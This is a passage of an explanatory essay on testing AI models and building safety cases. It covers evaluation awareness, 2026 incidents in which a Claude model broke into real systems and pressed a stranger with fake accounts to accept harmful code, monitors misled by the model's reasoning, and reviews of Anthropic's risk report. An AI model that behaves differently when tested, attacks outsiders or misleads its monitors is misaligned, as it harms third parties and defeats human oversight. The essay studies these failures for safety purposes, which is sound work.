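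π_θ(a | h, z),

which gives the probability of action a after the conversation so far, h, and the signal z. The model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on z. It doesn't need to intend anything, and a model that has merely overfitted to the format of the tests also counts.

Two different hypotheses θ and θ′ are *normatively indistinguishable* under E if they make every possible set of test results D equally likely:

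P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D.

The theorem applies when testers observe only finitely many interactions, the possible policies include some that depend on z, and two of the hypotheses agree throughout the tests but differ elsewhere. In that case, no test within E can determine which of the two hypotheses is true, because the probability of any test result is calculated from the model's action probabilities during the tests, and these are the same under both.

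Santos-Grueiro calls this a conditional result, and it depends mostly on the third assumption. The conclusion would follow even if no policy depended on z, just as the total and average rules for welfare agree on any number of cases in which the population is fixed.

Testers usually handle untested cases by drawing test cases at random from real use. The rule of three then applies to the cases they didn't draw, as long as the system doesn't react to signs of testing. If evaluation awareness does change its behaviour, the results may be unrepresentative even when the questions come from real users, because something else about the test could reveal that it is a test. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this, since they could reveal the same thing.

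Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

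The paper also proves that the less information the signal carries about testing, the less the model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. A closely related bound is easier to apply. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible guess from everything the model can see is right with probability q. Then the probability of any particular behaviour can differ between the two by at most

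2q − 1.

On the grid, someone who guesses "test" whenever the guardrails are present is right 75% of the time, so the rate of a behaviour can differ by up to 50 percentage points between tests and real use. The careless agent came close to that limit. If the best guess were right only 51% of the time, the rates could differ by at most 2 points. A limit of 2 points is reassuring for minor faults, but a model that never did anything catastrophic in a test could still do so in one real conversation in fifty.

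Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently in tests. The model learned to answer "refuse" when its instructions contained a particular announcement of an evaluation, and "comply" when they contained one of real use. It gave the intended answer every time on new requests with the same announcements.

When the announcements were reworded, the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of the outputs contained neither answer, so this is weaker evidence of hidden behaviour than it sounds. Of the 960 outputs that contained one, 959 were "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. The model had apparently learned to react to certain wording, not to a general idea of a test. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model with a separate mode for tests, but it can't show how often this happens by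 accident. It also suggests that testers should vary their wording, which would have exposed this model quickly.

### What the tests missed in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, and a later search found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

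A model's failure rate depends on the mixture of situations in which it is measured, so a rate from one mixture is weak evidence about another. There were four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and presumably very few combined internet access with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated exercises like that, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary exercises, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

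Anthropic had given the models involved its usual audit, but none of its tests included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The tests also failed to show that a training decision was important. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Its alignment tests showed a small difference between the versions, within normal run-to-run variation, so it chose the one trained without the exercises, which staff found more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

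In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic first explained the model's behaviour this way, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

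Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with edits. At one decision point, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test area about as often as before. Stating unambiguously that the system was real stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one instead.

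The timing of reminders also mattered a lot. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it did so in only 40%. A tester who tried only the first timing would have concluded that reminders work well.

### The October replay

A separate incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time the testers had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5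 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case offline. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated responses. They also stopped the model and asked whether attacking would harm a real person.

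After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often answered that continuing would harm someone, then continued. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models. The results are still strong evidence that a model's moral judgements can be a poor guide to what it does during a difficult task. A developer who had tested Mythos 5 on this case with only written questions would have got mostly good answers.

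Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they had too little information about the training to check.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Four of these models were in Anthropic's simulations as well, and the results differ a good deal:

| Model | Attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
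|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. For example, Anthropic counted using a fake identity, which Opus 4.8 did in 27% of the British runs. The scenarios also differed. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but the two columns give very different impressions of how safe the newer models are.

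Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, never attempted the last step in 300 runs, which were three repetitions of each of 100 scenarios. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 1% if all the runs were independent. Repetitions of the same scenario are not fully independent, and counting only the 100 scenarios raises the bound to 3%.

The larger problem is that the newer Anthropic models considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test. This possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had a clean record in 500 runs, but its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

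A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use if it concludes that the environment is simulated and nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model's reasoning treated something as fake in every run with a severely harmful action. In the British exercises, which were also simulated, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the computer's responses were fabricated, and it attempted the last step of an attack in 32%.

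The results are still concerning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real use, a model's reasoning indicated that it thought it was in a simulation. The July incidents also involved real systems that a model had described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the test fake. That seems right, because a model that attacks systems it believes are simulated will be dangerous when it mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

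### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding assistant working inside an AI company. Models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test there than in Petri, a widely used testing tool. The institute also took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them in the test environment, and asked models to distinguish the results from records of the real work. Because the tasks matched, any remaining clues had to come from the environment.

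This nearly measures q in the bound above, but a model's accuracy gives only a lower limit on q. A better guesser might find clues that this model missed, and a model may use a clue in its behaviour without mentioning it when asked.

In this more realistic environment, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI calls this its most encouraging finding, but it tried only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. A more realistic environment makes models less likely to recognise a test, but it doesn't show how they would behave in scenarios that weren't tried.

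Realistic tests can also be dangerous. A real internet connection makes a test more realistic, but it also allowed models to reach outsiders in July. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since stopped running many of its tests that use the internet, at least temporarily. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Without real internet access, developers have to rely on simulations, which capable models are getting better at spotting.

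### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. Two models that behave identically in every test can still work differently inside, so examining their internals could in principle tell them apart.

A model's written reasoning is the easiest thing to examine, and it was essential to both investigations of the July incidents, but it can mislead the people or programs that read it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

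Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into written descriptions and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second tool gives only single words, so Anthropic takes a result seriously when both tools agree.

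Better tools might one day detect a model's separate mode for tests before anything triggers it. Researchers would need to know which internal features reliably accompany good behaviour in new situations, which Santos-Grueiro notes is still an open problem. For now, the Anthropic investigators put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to their questions, but the model could produce both differently in a test.

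## How do developers build a case for deployment from partial evidence?

Developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It combines several kinds of evidence because neither a proof nor a set of tests can show on its own that a powerful AI model is safe to use.

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. After a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament required operators to get a licence for each nuclear site, and inspectors came to expect a written argument that the plant was safe. Britain extended the idea to offshore oil after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. Regulators can instead write detailed rules and check that operators follow them, but nobody yet knows which rules would make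 an advanced AI model safe.

### How doubt adds up

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Take the valve that must never open above 10 bar. Its safety depends on four claims:

1. The controller opens the valve only at a reading of 9.8 bar or less.
2. The sensor is never off by more than 0.2 bar.
3. The valve moves only on command.
4. The pressure does not jump between the reading and the opening.

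The evidence might be a machine-checked proof for the first claim, calibration records for the second, and equipment tests for the other two. The argument is that the valve is safe if all four claims are true.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of each claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

So four claims that each look fairly solid give her only about 66% confidence in the conclusion. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, she would need to be about 99.75% sure of each claim.

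Claims are often not independent. If one careless contractor calibrated the sensor and installed the valve, claims 2 and 3 may well both be false. When nobody knows how the claims are related, the engineer can say only that the chance of all four being true is between 60% and 90%. The conclusion may also be true even if a claim is false, since a faulty sensor, for example, does no harm if the pressure never gets near 10 bar. The 66% therefore measures how strongly this argument supports the conclusion, and the valve may be safer than that.

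Several arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. The engineer could check the sensor against its calibration records and against a second sensor of a different make. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of being flawed, and one sound check is enough to support the claim. If the flaws are independent, both checks are flawed only 1% of the time, so she can be 99% sure of the claim. Doing the same for all four claims would raise her confidence in the conclusion from 66% to 96%.

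This works much less well if the checks share an assumption. Suppose both rely on the same reference gauge, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each check still has a 10% chance of being flawed overall. The chance that both are flawed is then about 5.3% instead of 1%. However many checks she adds with that gauge, she can't be more than 95% sure.

In practice, people rarely have good grounds for numbers like these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. It concludes that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that trying can improve the case. That seems right, because someone who has to write down 90% for a claim will at least consider how it could be wrong.

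### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the arguments a developer can make into four kinds.

In an *inability* argument, a developer claims that the system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The developer might list the skills that a serious cyberattack requires and show that the model fails at easier versions of them. This argument doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do. But the testers have to get the model's best performance, since a model that lacks the right tools or holds back may fail at tasks it could otherwise do.

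A *control* argument accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe if left alone, and claims that safeguards around it would prevent one.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, developers claim that the system behaves well even though it could do serious harm. This requires good behaviour in tests to carry over to untested situations. One version relies on eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information the model has, including information its overseers would miss. If developers could do this reliably, they could check whether the model predicts that its own plan would hurt anyone. Current tools for reading a model's internals are not reliable enough for that.

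A *deference* argument relies on credible AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. It could help when a system is too complicated for people to assess, but they still need evidence that the adviser is credible. They can test it on questions whose answers they know, but must assume that it is equally reliable on other questions. The adviser may also have the same flaws as the system it is judging, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. In that case, its approval adds little independent evidence.

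*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, because the other three kinds of argument had no well-established methods and nobody had tried them under real conditions. It also predicted that inability arguments would stop working as models became more capable.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a detailed argument of this kind. Its 186 pages cover misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The misalignment section covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The safety question therefore arises even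 for a model the public never uses.

Anthropic considers a model that uses its extensive access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data for future models, and interfering in government decisions.

Misalignment is *pervasive* if it affects the model's behaviour in a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in situations narrow enough that training and testing could plausibly miss them. It is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and *unknown* otherwise.

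| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour seen so far looks like overeager attempts to finish a task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, and an alignment assessment |
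| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the difficulty of carrying out a harmful plan |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and staff would notice one |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Mostly Claim 1 |
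| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic looked for others and found none that changed the picture |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It is hard to do unnoticed, and few people have a motive |

Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after mitigation. Claims 7 and 8 set aside harm from unlisted threats and from deliberate tampering. The rest comes from known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each of these, the expected harm is

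(chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

Anthropic rates these quantities in words, so the numbers below are invented. One unit of harm is one catastrophe.

| Misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.001 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.0005 |
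| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 0.02 | 10% | 0.0002 |

The total is 0.0008, or 8 catastrophes per 10,000 such situations. Pervasive misalignment contributes the most to this total even though it is the least likely to exist, because it would do more damage and Anthropic would be less likely to stop it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Still, it shows which claims the conclusion depends on, so a critic can dispute one of them without disputing the whole report.

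He objects most clearly to Claims 6 and 7. On Claim 6, he argues that if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, so it is odd to expect the company to prevent the harm, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely". On Claim 7, he points out that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight threats in mind, so good defences against them are weak evidence about a ninth. Similarly, passing the tests that its writer used to develop it is weak evidence that a value specification is good.

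He also thinks the report focuses too much on deliberate sabotage. In his view, most of the damage in the July incidents at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing other goals, and it included accidental corruption of a training process.

### What depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Many of the other claims are inferred from the absence of observed problems. For example, Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models and concludes that the newer ones probably don't have it either. This inference works only if Anthropic would have seen the misalignment had it been there. The report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

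Suppose the expected harm is 0.0008 if Claim 1 is true and ten times as high if it is false. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should expect

0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.00152,

which is nearly twice the original figure. More than half of it comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. Under these assumptions, better evidence for Claim 1 would reduce the expected harm more than perfect evidence that known misalignment is harmless.

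Claims 1 and 3 may also be related, which would make the problem worse. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests that a model might need strong covert capabilities for coherent misaligned goals to survive training, because training would tend to remove goals that showed. Suppose 5% of models have such capabilities, and misaligned goals survive in 20% of those models but only 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have both the capabilities and the goals, and 95 would have only the goals. About half of the models with misaligned goals would therefore have strong covert capabilities. Oversight that works on 95% of all models could fail on that half.

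Redwood Research also doubts that current evidence shows alignment assessments are reliable. Researchers can check an assessment by training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing whether another team's tests find it. But finding it shows only that the tests can detect the kinds of flaws people know how to plant, and naturally occurring ones may be harder to find.

The July incidents also matter here because Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when it searched its records after the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice if something were badly wrong. The incidents show that Anthropic can overlook serious misbehaviour even when its models aren't trying to hide it, which weakens every inference that a problem is absent because Anthropic hasn't seen it. They are not evidence of covert capabilities, since the models concealed nothing.

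Claim 5 has a similar weakness. For the most common kind of threat, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would make several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company was watching, that staff would notice at least one, and that they would then stop the harm. All four steps must hold, so 90% confidence in each would again give 66% confidence in the whole argument if they were independent. Repeated attempts make the third step more likely. If Anthropic had an independent 5% chance of noticing each attempt, it would notice at least one of 50 attempts 92% of the time. But attempts by copies of the same model are likely to resemble each other, so the true figure could be much lower.

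### From "very low" to "low"

The report lists four limitations of its argument:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Their capabilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

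Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers the third especially worrying in combination with deception, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it. That would also undermine Claim 1, since its main evidence is that models do badly on certain tests.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating. Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less confident in the argument as a whole, even though it hadn't changed the conclusion of any particular step. This was reasonable, because incidents that surprise a company are evidence against its general picture of its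 models, even if they don't fall under any of its eight claims.

Mowshowitz disagrees that the arguments supported a rating of "very low". Under Claim 8, the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He leans toward calling the overall risk "medium", though he admits that none of these terms has a strict definition. Without strict definitions, it is hard to say how much the risk rose between the two reports, or what evidence would have required a different rating.

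### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic had tried out this kind of report the year before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed in summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the report. A later Anthropic assessment rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

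The pilot already contained the main ideas of the 2026 argument. It relied partly on Claude Opus 4's apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals and partly on its limited ability to carry out complicated sabotage undetected. According to Anthropic (2025), the evidence was stronger against extended schemes than against one-off harmful actions. People could notice any of the many steps in an extended scheme, but a single harmful action might occur in a situation that no test covered. The 2026 report makes nearly the same distinction, calling pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" but making only a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment.

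The later report is easier to criticise because its claims are numbered and each has its own evidence. However, the models had improved in the meantime, which weakened arguments based on their limited ability. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low after requesting and receiving further non-public evidence. In March 2026, it reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

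### METR's October review

METR was more critical of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the July models was low. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

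They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is serious because a method that would rate the risk "low" either way gives no reason to believe the rating. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

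Anthropic and METR reached the same rating for partly different reasons. Having two arguments usually makes a conclusion more secure, but a model that was good at hiding its abilities would undermine both of these. METR's argument requires that people can tell what the models are able to do, and Anthropic's requires that the models can't hide much.

METR's reason, that the model's abilities are limited, will also stop holding sooner. A developer can't reuse that argument for a much more capable model without repeating the tests on it, and at some point the tests will no longer support the argument. If the safeguards and alignment training haven't improved by then, METR would have little reason to agree.

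Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

### The case against safety cases

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the plane the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the plane.

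He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards on its list unresolved. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, because their task is to show that it is safe. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is dangerous instead. She also complains that supporters of safety cases have published little evidence that they work better than other kinds of regulation.

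This objection applies strongly to AI companies, which write their own safety cases and make money from deployment. An engineer working on the valve at least knows what a burst pipe looks like, but the writer of an AI safety case has to judge, for example, whether strange behaviour in a test was a harmless mistake or a sign of something worse, and can easily choose the convenient answer without noticing.

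*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI alignment researchers have adopted the form of safety cases without enough of the method. It comes from researchers in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for other industries. In that field, engineers produce a diagram of claims and evidence only at the end of a long process of identifying hazards, changing the design, and recording why they made each decision. The paper shows how established methods could improve existing drafts of AI safety cases, using an example about dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing other aims.

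Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for formal auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that outsiders can work out what good standards would be.

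### Reviewers, defeaters and updates

Supporters of safety cases have three main replies, and each one helps with part of the problem.

Independent review can correct for a writer's bias. In May 2026, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published a revised review that took them into account. QinetiQ could have provided a similar check for the Nimrod, but no one there read the reports.

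Reviewers can also agree with a developer's overall conclusion but dispute an important finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had also concluded that the models had not passed its early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contributions, but METR thought they might already have.

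Outsiders can't fully check who was right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published report, calling it proprietary. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on removed material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR gets access only if the company agrees, and critics doubt that such a reviewer can act as a real check.

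The second reply answers Leveson more directly. Assurance 2.0 requires the writers of a safety case to search for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. Suppose technicians calibrated the valve's sensor at 20°C, but the pipe runs at 90°C. Every calibration record is correct, but the claim about the sensor may still be wrong. A defeater for Claim 1 would be a reason to think that models weren't trying their best when they did badly in the tests of covert capabilities.

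Writers can't investigate every possible defeater, so they have to choose which ones to work on. Suppose a case depends on four independent claims, three at 90% and one at 60%. Together they support the conclusion at 44%. Raising one of the stronger claims to 99% would increase this to only 48%, while raising the weakest to 90% would increase it to 66%. People are often tempted to work on the stronger claims anyway, because adding another test of a well-understood kind is easier than working on a question that nobody knows how to answer.

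Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second team write a *risk case*, arguing that the system is dangerous, and that decision-makers weigh it against the safety case. This deals with the bias that Leveson describes, provided that the second team has the same access to evidence as the first and isn't penalized if its argument prevails.

Anthropic's August report takes a small step in this direction by including Claude's review of the risk assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern he shares, that Anthropic's training may have fitted the models to what its alignment assessment measures. This criticism is useful regardless of its source, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. Claude's approval would have been much less useful, because a model with the flaws the assessment was looking for might also have approved.

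Finally, developers can revise a safety case while the system is in use. They should state in advance which observations would count against the case, so that nobody has to decide after an accident whether it matters. For the valve, one such observation would be a sensor reading that differs from a freshly calibrated sensor's by more than 0.2 bar. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was such a revision, although the company had not said beforehand what would trigger it.

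Developers can also widen a system's use in stages, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally, on a limited basis and in places with better controls. The review before that deployment was much shorter than a full one and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model, because little other evidence existed yet.

Updates only help if they are made soon after the models change. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood a month earlier, and staff had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the July incident at UK AISI when the report came out. By the time METR's review appeared in October, the assessment was three months old and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.

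## When is it reasonable to deploy on a safety claim that is unproven?

A safety case gives decision-makers an estimate of the risk, but they still have to decide whether the risk is low enough and consider how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

### When the argument may be flawed

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. The overall chance is

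P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of a catastrophe (X) if its argument (A) is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. Suppose the argument looks excellent, so the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. This added risk remains even if the report concludes that a catastrophe is impossible.

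Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. For AI, where the methods are new, the chance of a flaw is probably much higher. If a safety case gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed and the risk is actually 2%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, or about 20 times the stated figure.

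If a risk estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The possibility of a mistake doesn't always justify raising an estimate, though. As *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains, a lottery may be fixed, but that gives no reason to think it is fixed in favour of one particular ticket holder.

Physicists made this kind of mistake before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State. They estimated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found an error. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of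 safety, but nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe, but its operators had relied on a flawed argument.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
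- *Model.* An American nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive heating.

Machine-checked proofs can nearly eliminate the first kind. They don't help much with the other two, which correspond to errors in the world model.

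Independent arguments help with all three. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, physicists gave three reasons not to worry. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done the damage people feared. Even stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

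This is much better than relying on one argument, but it doesn't justify unlimited confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind that analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that all three arguments are wrong is far greater. In the journal version of their paper, Ord and colleagues (2010) conclude that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

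### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might set off a fusion reaction among the nitrogen nuclei in the air, which could spread around the world. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case against this.

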